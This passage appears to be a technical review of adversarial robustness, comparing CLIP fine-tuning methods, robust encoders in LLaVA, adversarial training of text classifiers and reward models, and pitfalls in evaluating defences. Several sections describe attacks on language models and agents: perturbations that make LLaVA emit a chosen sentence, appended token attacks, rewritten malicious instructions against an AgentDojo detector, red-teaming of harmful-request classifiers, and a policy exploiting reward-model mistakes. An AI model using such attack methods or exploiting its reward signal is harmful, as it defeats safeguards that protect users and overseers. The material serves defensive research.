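| Encoder | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, 13 other datasets | Robust, ImageNet | Robust, 13 other datasets |
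|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 43.6% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 42.3% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 52.4% | 45.9% |

On the training classes, the classification loss is clearly better. With a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA beats FARE by 16.2 points under attack and even raises CLIP's clean accuracy. On the other datasets, TeCoA's lead under attack shrinks to half a point, and FARE is 7 points more accurate on clean images. The argument that a classification stage removes a competing loss still holds for ImageNet, but it doesn't imply good accuracy on other data, such as a car dataset where TeCoA lowered clean accuracy from 77.9% to 50.1%.

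FARE is weaker than TeCoA at larger attack budgets. Under a 4/255 attack, the encoders trained at 2/255 scored 20.5% with FARE and 27.0% with TeCoA on the 13 other datasets.

### The AdvFLYP experiment

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* compares AdvFLYP with four earlier methods, all on CLIP ViT-B/32. AdvFLYP trained on one million image–caption pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, a public web collection. The other methods trained on ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million images. Training used two PGD steps with a budget of 1/255, and AdvFLYP used batches of 256 pairs.

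The fourth earlier method, TGA-ZSR, comes from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024). It adds a term to the classification loss to keep the encoder's attention on the image regions relevant to the class name.

The table gives averages over 14 datasets, none of them ImageNet, with a test budget of 1/255. CW is a ten-step attack based on the work of Carlini and Wagner.

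| Method | Clean | Ten-step PGD | CW | AutoAttack | Average of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 3.94% | 0.05% | 2.35% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 23.35% | 20.97% | 22.08% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 33.04% | 32.17% | 33.00% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 34.87% | 33.89% | 34.87% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 38.24% | 0.07% | 25.41% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 35.90% | 34.94% | 35.61% |
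| AdvFLYP, regularised | 55.84% | 39.15% | 38.30% | 37.74% | 38.39% |

Plain AdvFLYP is most comparable to TeCoA, since neither uses the original model as a guide. AdvFLYP is 2.6 points higher in average robust accuracy and 2.9 points higher in clean accuracy. Regularised AdvFLYP and PMG-AFT both use the original model as a guide, and AdvFLYP is 3.5 points higher in average robust accuracy and 1.6 points higher in clean accuracy. FARE has the highest clean accuracy of the fine-tuned models, 3.6 points above regularised AdvFLYP, but its robust accuracy is 16.3 points lower.

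The penalty on matching probabilities raised AdvFLYP's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.94% to 37.40%, while the penalty on features left it almost unchanged but raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%. Training the text encoder as well lowered the regularised version's AutoAttack accuracy from 37.74% to 33.89%.

AdvFLYP's advantage varies between datasets. Averaged over the three attacks, the regularised version beat PMG-AFT by 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on Stanford Cars, but it was 2.7 points behind on a dataset of pet breeds. The lead narrowed against larger attack budgets, which none of the models had trained for. Regularised AdvFLYP scored 21.69% against PMG-AFT's 18.31% at 2/255, and 5.93% against 4.00% at 4/255.

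The order reverses on ImageNet itself, where PMG-AFT scored 39.42% under ten-step PGD and 61.74% on clean images, compared with 31.15% and 52.43% for regularised AdvFLYP. PMG-AFT's lead disappears on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the ImageNet classes as paintings, toys and other renditions. It scored 40.95% under attack there and AdvFLYP 42.45%, so familiar classes alone don't explain its lead on ImageNet.

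### How far the baselines can be trusted

TGA-ZSR's collapse under AutoAttack is suspicious, because Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, trained their own TGA-ZSR model and measured 37.66% accuracy at 1/255 under two of AutoAttack's attacks. One of the two evaluations may be faulty, or the models may differ importantly. Without the AutoAttack result, TGA-ZSR would be ahead of plain AdvFLYP and close to the regularised version.

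FARE's low robustness may also depend on the training settings. Cui and colleagues found it about as robust as TeCoA at 1/255 (38.66% and 38.43%), whereas in the AdvFLYP experiment it was about 11 points behind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, compared FARE with TeCoA and PMG-AFT and again found it the least robust and the most accurate on clean images. Both that experiment and the AdvFLYP one used two attack steps in training, while Schlarmann and colleagues used ten. A weak training attack may hurt FARE most, but TeCoA also benefits from a stronger one. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaced TeCoA's original two-step settings with ten-step ones for this reason. The evidence for AdvFLYP's lead is therefore strongest for two-step training.

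### The loss or the training data

AdvFLYP changed both the loss and the data, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. Additional experiments in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* help separate them. All figures here are for AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over the same 14 datasets.

| Training images | Text | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | Classification (TeCoA) | 32.17% |
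| ImageNet | Class names | Image–text matching | 31.23% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Classification with guidance (PMG-AFT) | 33.89% |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | Image–text matching, regularised | 36.93% |
| One million web images | Web captions | Image–text matching, regularised | 37.74% |

Switching to the matching loss did not help when the text was just a class name. One likely reason is that the loss treats every caption in the batch except the image's own as wrong. A batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes contains about 33 same-class pairs on average, so the loss treats some correct captions as wrong.

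The result improved when a small vision-language model described each ImageNet image separately. This variant closed 3.0 points of the 3.9-point gap between PMG-AFT and regularised AdvFLYP without any web images, so most of the gain in robustness seems to come from combining the matching loss with more detailed text. The web images may still matter for clean accuracy, which this comparison did not cover. Fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 clean images raised its average accuracy slightly to 62.14% with web pairs and lowered it to 60.46% with ImageNet.

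AdvFLYP also needs many image–caption pairs. When trained on 100,000 pairs instead of a million, the regularised version had a robust accuracy of 31.79%, lower than that of PMG-AFT trained on all of ImageNet.

Cui and colleagues trained every method on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 and a budget of 2/255, and averaged results over 16 datasets including ImageNet. Their own method, TRAG, penalises changes to the image features most strongly in the directions where small changes to a text move its vector furthest.

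| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 50.89% | 25.90% |
| AdvFLYP | 57.00% | 28.98% |
| FARE | 59.37% | 30.14% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.51% | 32.46% |
| TRAG | 61.79% | 35.05% |

FARE now beats AdvFLYP on both measures, and PMG-AFT is more robust than AdvFLYP. Captions don't come with a fixed set of classes, so the class-based methods had to be adapted. As a result, the table mainly compares ways of staying close to the original model. It still suggests that AdvFLYP's lead over FARE and PMG-AFT depends on the data, the settings or both.

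A classification loss can also work well on unseen classes if training limits how far the features move from the original model's. Cui and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet labels with an added penalty on the distance between its features for attacked images and the original model's features for clean ones. At 2/255, the model reached 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy over the 16 datasets, compared with 49.20% and 26.33% for TeCoA. Different training settings may account for part of the gap. TRAG's more elaborate penalty added less than a percentage point to either figure.

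*Finetune Like You Pretrain* found little benefit from adding a feature penalty to TeCoA, but its penalty used the original model's features for *attacked* images as the target, and these are less reliable than its features for clean images. For a model that must handle unseen classes, a classification loss with a penalty that keeps features close to the original model's clean-image features is a sensible first choice when only labelled images are available. If a large set of captioned images is available, AdvFLYP is worth testing against this approach.

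The wording of the class descriptions is also worth checking. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that attacks made against a single template, such as "a photo of a dog", may fail when the classifier uses richer descriptions. Training against an average over several descriptions improved zero-shot robustness on 16 datasets.

### Robust encoders inside multimodal language models

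Many language models that accept images use CLIP's image encoder. In LLaVA, a small projection network converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. An attacker who can disturb the image features can therefore change the model's answers. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255, without retraining anything else. Attacks at 4/255 that tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with either replacement. On unattacked images, LLaVA's answers were better with FARE than with TeCoA, as expected from a method that preserves the full feature vector.

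Cui and colleagues repeated this kind of replacement in 2026 with encoders trained on ImageNet at 2/255. They scored image captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. On COCO, under a strong combination of attacks at 2/255, the scores were 35.8 for PMG-AFT, 40.4 for TeCoA, 70.1 for FARE and 73.5 for TRAG. PMG-AFT scored lower than TeCoA here even though it had been more robust as a zero-shot classifier, so zero-shot accuracy is not a reliable way to choose an encoder for LLaVA.

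In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) instead trained LLaVA's projection and language model around each encoder, so the encoder did not need to stay close to CLIP's original features. Their strongest encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and the larger AdvXLCLIP-H, were adversarially pretrained on web images and text. AdvXL-H had the same kind of pretraining and was then adversarially fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. The scores below are CIDEr averages over two captioning datasets.

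| Encoder | Clean | One attack, 4/255 | One attack, 8/255 | Combined attacks, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.7 | 32.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

The comparison between AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H is direct evidence against always adding an ImageNet classification stage. The encoder without this stage scored 17 points higher on clean images and 11 points higher under the combined attacks. The gap was even larger on questions about text in images, where clean accuracy was 42.3% without the stage and 21.0% with it. ImageNet labels name the main object in a photograph, so training on them does little to make an encoder retain information about text in the image.

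Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower robustness to the requirement that its features stay close to CLIP's. That may be part of the explanation, but the AdvXLCLIP encoders also had far more adversarial training data.

They also tried adversarial training of LLaVA itself, with three PGD steps at 4/255. When they started from the original CLIP encoder, this lowered the clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave no protection against the combined attacks at 8/255. When they started from AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the captioning score under those attacks from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions about images from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered the clean captioning score by 4.0 points. These gains required a frozen image encoder, and when training updated the encoder too, the captioning score under attack fell to 35.1.

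## Classifier heads on language models

A model pretrained to predict words can become a text classifier in much the same way as an image model, with a new head and further training. Adversarial training makes text classifiers much harder to fool with the kinds of attack they trained on, but the protection often doesn't extend to other kinds.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its backbone turns each token into a vector that also reflects the surrounding text, and an output layer turns a vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. To build a classifier, one replaces the output layer with a head that produces one score per class, then fine-tunes the network on labelled texts. In models that read from left to right, the head usually takes the last token's vector, because only that vector can reflect the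 entire text. BERT, an older model trained to fill in hidden words, has a special token whose vector is meant for the head.

The inherited classifier keeps the language model's original output layer. To use it, one describes the task in words, asks for the label, and compares the model's scores for the possible answers. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) compares this approach with a fine-tuned head on five multiple-choice benchmarks, where random guessing averages 35%. The fine-tuned head scores each possible answer separately and picks the one with the highest score.

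| Model | Asking for the answer's letter | Comparing the probabilities of the full answers | Fine-tuned with a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 40.7% | 51.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 68.8% | 59.2% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 82.6% | 68.5% | 92.7% |

Most of the gain comes from fine-tuning rather than the head. Sood and Savelka also fine-tuned the same models to write the answer's letter, and the models with a classifier head were only 2 to 3 points better at the two smaller sizes. Above 3 billion parameters, the two methods did not differ significantly.

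Whether a second stage is justified for ordinary text classification depends on the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that prompting large models was worse or only slightly better than fine-tuning small ones on four benchmarks of reviews, news and encyclopaedia entries, and cost up to 100 times as much. But in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model at judging sentiment, though most did worse at recognising genre and topic.

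The starting checkpoint also affects performance. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that detect harmful requests and answers. They worked better when training started from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku than from a version already trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant, probably because assistant training teaches a broad idea of harm that conflicts with the narrower definition the classifier needs.

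### Why text needs different adversarial training

PGD can change a pixel by two levels and still produce a valid image, but it can't make such small changes to text because words are discrete. One option is to search over real text by swapping words for synonyms, changing characters or adding new text. Another is to run PGD on the word vectors, which are continuous. This takes less compute, but the perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any text an attacker could write.

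Text also has no standard perturbation budget like 8/255. A study may limit the number of edits, the list of permitted synonyms or the length of the added text, so robust accuracies from different studies are rarely comparable. Even within one study, the number of permitted versions of an input can vary widely between datasets. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allowed synonym substitutions on two datasets. A typical input from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, has about 1,800 versions, few enough to check them all. A typical film review from the IMDB dataset has about 10⁸⁴.

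The edits must also leave the correct label unchanged, which is harder to guarantee for word changes than for small pixel changes. Searching over text is slow, so researchers often reuse adversarial examples instead of making new ones for every batch.

### Forgetting during adversarial fine-tuning

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with improved pretraining, and tracked how far the weights moved from their pretrained values. The distance kept growing during adversarial fine-tuning and ended larger when the loss emphasized robustness more. They interpreted this as forgetting, meaning that the network was losing general knowledge of language that would have helped it resist attacks.

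The distance alone is weak evidence, since a robust classifier may simply need different weights. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights lowered robust accuracy in six of eight comparisons with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues argue that what matters is the information in the features, and their remedy, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), tries to preserve that. It adds one more term, with an adjustable weight, to the TRADES loss:

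L_info = −average over i of log [ exp( h(sᵢ, tᵢ) ) / Σⱼ exp( h(sᵢ, tⱼ) ) ]

Here sᵢ is the current network's feature vector for the attacked version of text i, and tᵢ is the original pretrained model's feature vector for the unaltered text. The function h passes both vectors through small trainable networks and divides the cosine similarity of the outputs by 0.2. L_info is small only when the features of an attacked text are enough to pick out the original text from the others in the batch.

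All the texts in the batch belong to the same class. Otherwise, L_info would also push texts of the same class apart across the whole feature space, which works against the classification loss. Without this restriction, robust accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons.

The table gives accuracy under PWWS, the stronger of the two synonym attacks against the adversarially trained models.

| Dataset and backbone | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Clean, RIFT | Robust, ordinary | Robust, adversarial | Robust, RIFT |
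|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 93.1% | 74.6% or 78.1% | 78.3% | 40.7% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 94.9% | 80.1% | 84.2% | 45.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| SNLI, BERT | 89.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 19.4% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 91.3% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 20.4% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

Adversarial fine-tuning adds 18 to 60 points of robust accuracy. RIFT adds another 1.2 to 3.0 points and recovers only part of the lost clean accuracy.

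Dong and colleagues give two figures for the clean accuracy of adversarially trained BERT on IMDB. The lower one, 74.6%, is below the same model's 74.8% accuracy under the other synonym attack, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same texts. The higher figure is therefore more plausible. If it is correct, RIFT improves clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### Larger models and more training

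In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) put classification heads on two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The six tasks were recognising spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. Their main attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens to append to the text.

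They report attack success, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack makes the model misclassify. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 20% attack success therefore has 76% robust accuracy.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made less difference for Qwen2.5.

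Howe and colleagues then trained the Pythia models and the Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 more texts using the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

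Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness. Attackers had an advantage at every size tested. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the same success rate by less than doubling its own compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues extrapolate from that trend to suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

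### Attacks that training did not include

The same experiments show that the protection can be narrow. It held when the attack ran for twice as many steps, and against a weaker attack that also added text at the end. When the added text came 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones often kept less. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the start. The networks may have learned, in part, to ignore suspicious text at the end of the input.

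*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several kinds of adversarial training on models whose new head gives a text a single score. The rerankers, which have 0.6 billion parameters, score how relevant a passage is to a search, and the reward models, which have 3 billion, score how good an answer is. The table shows attack success.

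| Model | Adversarial training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | None | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% |
| Reranker | PGD on word vectors | 91.1% | 97.6% | 20.1% |
| Reranker | Added text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Reranker | Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| Reward model | None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 2.3% |
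| Reward model | Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 1.8% |
| Reward model | PGD on word vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 2.0% |
| Reward model | Added text | 85.0% | 92.0% | 0.03% |
| Reward model | Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 0.03% |

Training rerankers on added text almost eliminated their vulnerability to it but slightly increased their vulnerability to the other attacks. Combined training, which also included word swaps, gave the broadest protection and barely changed performance on ordinary inputs. The success rates for edits and swaps remain high partly because the attacker could make up to 512 changes. Against the reranker with combined training, attacks using simple edits took an average of 273 steps instead of 122, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

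Robust reward models are also useful for training language models, which can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes when trained to maximise its scores. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using either ordinary or adversarially trained reward models. In one comparison, a separate judge model rated the answers from the Llama trained with adversarially trained rewards as better 46.1% of the time and those from the Llama trained with ordinary rewards as better 39.9% of the time, with the rest tied.

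Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, adversarially trained a BERT spam classifier and tested it on attacks they had left out of training. The robustness carried over almost completely to attacks similar to the training ones, but much less to attacks that replace letters with look-alike characters. These replacements change the tokens the classifier receives, even though the message looks the same to a person.

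### Training only the head of a harmful-text detector

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) adversarially trained a small head on a frozen text encoder. The resulting detector removes malicious instructions from material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. They trained the head either on perturbed features or on paraphrases written by another language model. In testing, the attacker rewrote each instruction over six attempts, using the results of earlier attempts.

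These results are from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The adversarial weight is the share of the training loss that comes from adversarial examples.

| Detector | Adversarial weight | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.8% | 52.5% |
| Clean head | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| Head trained on perturbed features | 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% |
| Head trained on paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% |
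| Head trained on perturbed features | 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% |
| Head trained on paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% |

A classifier head trained without adversarial examples already stops most attacks. Adversarial training stops more but also makes the agent less useful. Training on perturbed features works about as well as training on real paraphrases, and it takes little compute because the attack starts at the features and doesn't require backpropagating through the encoder. Adversarial linear probing on images does require that step.

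The harm to the agent's performance is hard to measure precisely. On a harder benchmark, Liu and colleagues raised the clean detector's threshold so that it removed fewer sentences. This should have helped the agent, but task completion fell from 36.7% to 23.3%, so differences of ten points on that benchmark may be due to chance.

Frozen features are also useful in Anthropic's later detectors. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal features a language model computes while answering. On a fixed set of attacks, the probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers and needed almost no extra computation. The final system combined both and flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew out fully detailed answers to all eight harmful target questions.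 These results don't show how much adversarial training of the probes would add.

### Which image findings hold for text

Updating the whole network on adversarial examples clearly makes text classifiers more robust, and preserving information from the pretrained features helps a little more. To do this, Dong and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model's features for attacked inputs with the original model's features for clean inputs, an approach that also worked well for CLIP.

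The loss of clean accuracy is less consistent. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered the clean accuracy of Dong and colleagues' classifiers by 4 to 15 points, while Howe and colleagues saw little or no loss. One possible reason is that synonym swaps change the words that determine the label, whereas a classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant text at the end of the input. Another is that Dong and colleagues chose the weight on robustness to maximise robust accuracy.

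Liu and colleagues' text test was much easier to pass than the image test because their attacker had to write a working instruction and could not follow gradients through the encoder. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the finding that an adversarial head on an ordinary image backbone has almost no robustness.

None of these text studies tested whether a robustly pretrained backbone makes a better starting point, or whether training the head adversarially before the rest of the network prevents damage to the features. Howe and colleagues started with clean fine-tuning and then strengthened the attack, much like Epsilon-Scheduling, but did not compare this with using a full-strength attack from the start. Robust overfitting is also an open question for these classifiers. Dong and colleagues used early stopping as a precaution but did not report how much robustness the model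 would have lost in later epochs.

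## Checking a reported gain in robust accuracy

A reported gain in robust accuracy may come from a weak attack instead of a better classifier. Even if the attack is strong, the gain may come from extra data, longer training or a change of norm rather than from the second stage. Readers can often spot these problems in the published tables.

### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient leads towards a perturbation that fools the classifier. In gradient masking, such perturbations exist within the budget, but the gradients don't help an attacker find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, without exceeding the original perturbation budgets. Adversarial training held up much better, and the CIFAR-10 network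 from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% robust accuracy.

Gradients can become useless in several ways. Rounding pixel values, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. To handle this, Athalye and colleagues round as usual when computing the prediction but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A long chain of computation, such as an optimisation loop that cleans up the image before classification, can also make the gradient vanish or explode. Vanishing gradients are still a problem. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, from CVPR 2026, reports that earlier tests significantly overestimated the robustness of these networks, which communicate through brief pulses.

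Ordinary adversarial training may also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites evidence that TRADES, a common loss for adversarial fine-tuning, can do so at some batch sizes, learning rates and values of β.

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than one that does.
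- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random perturbations fool the classifier where gradient-based attacks fail.
- Attacks hardly succeed more often as the budget grows.

A classifier can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the standard precautions, which are to use several different attacks, adapt at least one to the defence, and check that each has converged. A simple convergence check is to double the number of attack steps and see whether robust accuracy falls.

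Even AutoAttack can miss a weakness that a simple adapted attack finds. One CIFAR-10 model adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing robust network. The new model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, 4.7 points above the original network's 66.56%. According to RobustBench, including perturbations made against the original network in the evaluation lowered the new model's score to 64.20%, 2.4 points below the original network's. This check suits any second stage added to an existing model, because the starting model is always available.

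### Randomness and expectation over transformation

Some classifiers add random noise to each input before classifying it. If an attacker computes the gradient only once, it reflects one noise pattern, but the next prediction uses another. The perturbation may then fail because the gradient was noisy, even though a better perturbation exists.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average over the random choices. If t is a random transformation of the input, each attack step uses

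∇ₓ E[ L( g(f(t(x))), y ) ] ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( g(f(tᵢ(x))), y )

where t₁, …, t_m are m independent draws. The attacker needs to know how the classifier chooses its noise, but not which noise it will use next.

Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and the noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. Since PGD for an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign, most of its steps cancel out, and the pixel moves in the right direction at 8% of full speed on average. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the sign is right 84% of the time and the average speed rises to 68%. But each step then takes 100 times as much computation.

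A randomized classifier may get the same image right once and wrong the next time, so a paper should state whether it scores a single prediction, an average over many, or a majority vote.

### The case of frozen diffusion features

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* is a good test case because its classifiers are randomized and its results contain several warning signs. Yagoda and colleagues add noise to an image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model, and train a small head on the features from one block of the network. The timestep sets the amount of noise. The heads train only on clean labels, with no adversarial examples.

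These are the CIFAR-10 results, with an ordinary vision transformer for comparison. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size.

| Classifier | Clean | One-step FGSM | Ten-step PGD | Twenty-step PGD | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, block 8, timestep 30 | 77.00% | 64.94% | 77.35% | 49.19% | 40.93% | 5.00% |
| Linear head, block 8, timestep 10 | 81.00% | 72.38% | 81.27% | 60.64% | 59.55% | 4.00% |
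| Linear head, block 7, timestep 10 | 82.00% | 39.10% | 81.59% | 5.59% | 6.92% | 5.00% |
| Attention head, block 8, timestep 50 | 81.00% | 47.52% | 80.96% | 34.05% | 33.40% | 46.00% |
| Attention head, block 8, timestep 90 | 73.00% | 47.98% | 73.79% | 39.43% | 44.38% | 56.00% |
| Attention head, block 7, timestep 90 | 71.00% | 44.13% | 71.06% | 34.81% | 41.09% | 53.00% |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 97.88% | 44.01% | 52.04% | 0.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

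The clearest problem is that all three attention heads have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than under APGD. With block 8 and timestep 50, for example, it is 46.00% under AutoAttack but 33.40% under APGD. AutoAttack includes APGD and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails, so its score can't be higher for a fixed model tested on the same images with the same attack settings. Something must have differed between the tests, such as the random noise, the images or the attack settings.

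The ten-step PGD results are also suspicious. Four of the six heads score slightly higher under this attack than on clean images. Randomness can't fully explain this, because the ordinary transformer adds no noise but still loses more accuracy to a single FGSM step than to ten PGD steps. The ten-step attack was probably badly configured.

Sample size may explain part of the discrepancy. The paper doesn't give the number of test images. The heads' clean and AutoAttack scores are all whole numbers, while the other scores have decimals. That pattern would fit an AutoAttack test on only 100 images, though rounding would also produce it. With 100 images, the standard error on 46% is about 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 56%, and the APGD score of 33.40% falls just outside it.

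Huang and colleagues then applied a simple EOT attack to the head with block 8 and timestep 50, and robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. Even if each figure came from a separate sample of 100 images, a drop of 28.7 points would be about 4.6 standard errors, far too large to be chance. Most of the reported robustness appeared only because the earlier attack handled the noise badly.

Some robustness may remain. Huang and colleagues' linear probe with fixed noise still beat an ordinary classifier against small perturbations, though it needed robust training to compete. They also adversarially fine-tuned a diffusion encoder together with its head, and the resulting model scored 55.76% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A wide ResNet adversarially trained from scratch scored 55.27%, so diffusion pretraining gave little advantage in this comparison, although the architectures differed.

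Peer review doesn't always catch impossible results. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference even though its reported accuracy was higher under attack than without an attack. Correcting one line of the evaluation code raised the attack's success rate to 100%.

Errors can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In one case, an attack seemed to reduce a defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors* (2025) found that the attack's perturbations were far over the budget and clearly visible. Measuring the largest perturbation after every test would catch this mistake.

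### How many test images are enough

For n independent images and a measured robust accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, it is 7.1 percentage points with 50 images, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. In an example from Croce and colleagues' software instructions, a model with 59.53% robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set scores 52% on the first 50 images, even though the example uses only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

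Testing two models on the same images gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate samples. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, model A alone withstands the attack on 60 and model B alone on 40. The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. With separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. Neither figure includes variation between training runs, so checking a small gain also requires several runs with different random seeds.

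Shorter tests are fine for comparing models with each other, but not with published scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images, 40 attack steps instead of 100, and no FAB attack. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. This difference is as large as some reported gains, such as the increase from 67.31% to 67.86% that Huang and colleagues obtained by matching a classifier's features to a diffusion model's.

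### Isolating the second stage

Five versions of the same pretrained model would separate the main effects of a second stage:

- the inherited classifier, without further training
- a new head trained on clean images
- a new head trained on adversarial images
- full fine-tuning on clean images
- full fine-tuning on adversarial images

The four trained versions need the same labelled data and compute, and their tests need the same images, attack, norm and budget. The table explains the useful differences, and its last column applies them to Hua and colleagues' Caltech-256 results for a robust Swin transformer, which had no inherited classifier for the new classes.

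| Difference | What it measures | Robust accuracy, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean head minus inherited classifier | The effect of training a new head only to classify | – |
| Adversarial head minus clean head | The effect of adversarial examples when only the head can change | +7.4 points |
| Clean full fine-tuning minus clean head | The effect of changing the features without an attacker | −46.9 points |
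| Adversarial full fine-tuning minus adversarial head | The effect of changing the features under attack | −5.3 points |
| Adversarial minus clean full fine-tuning | The effect of adversarial examples when every weight can change | +49.0 points |
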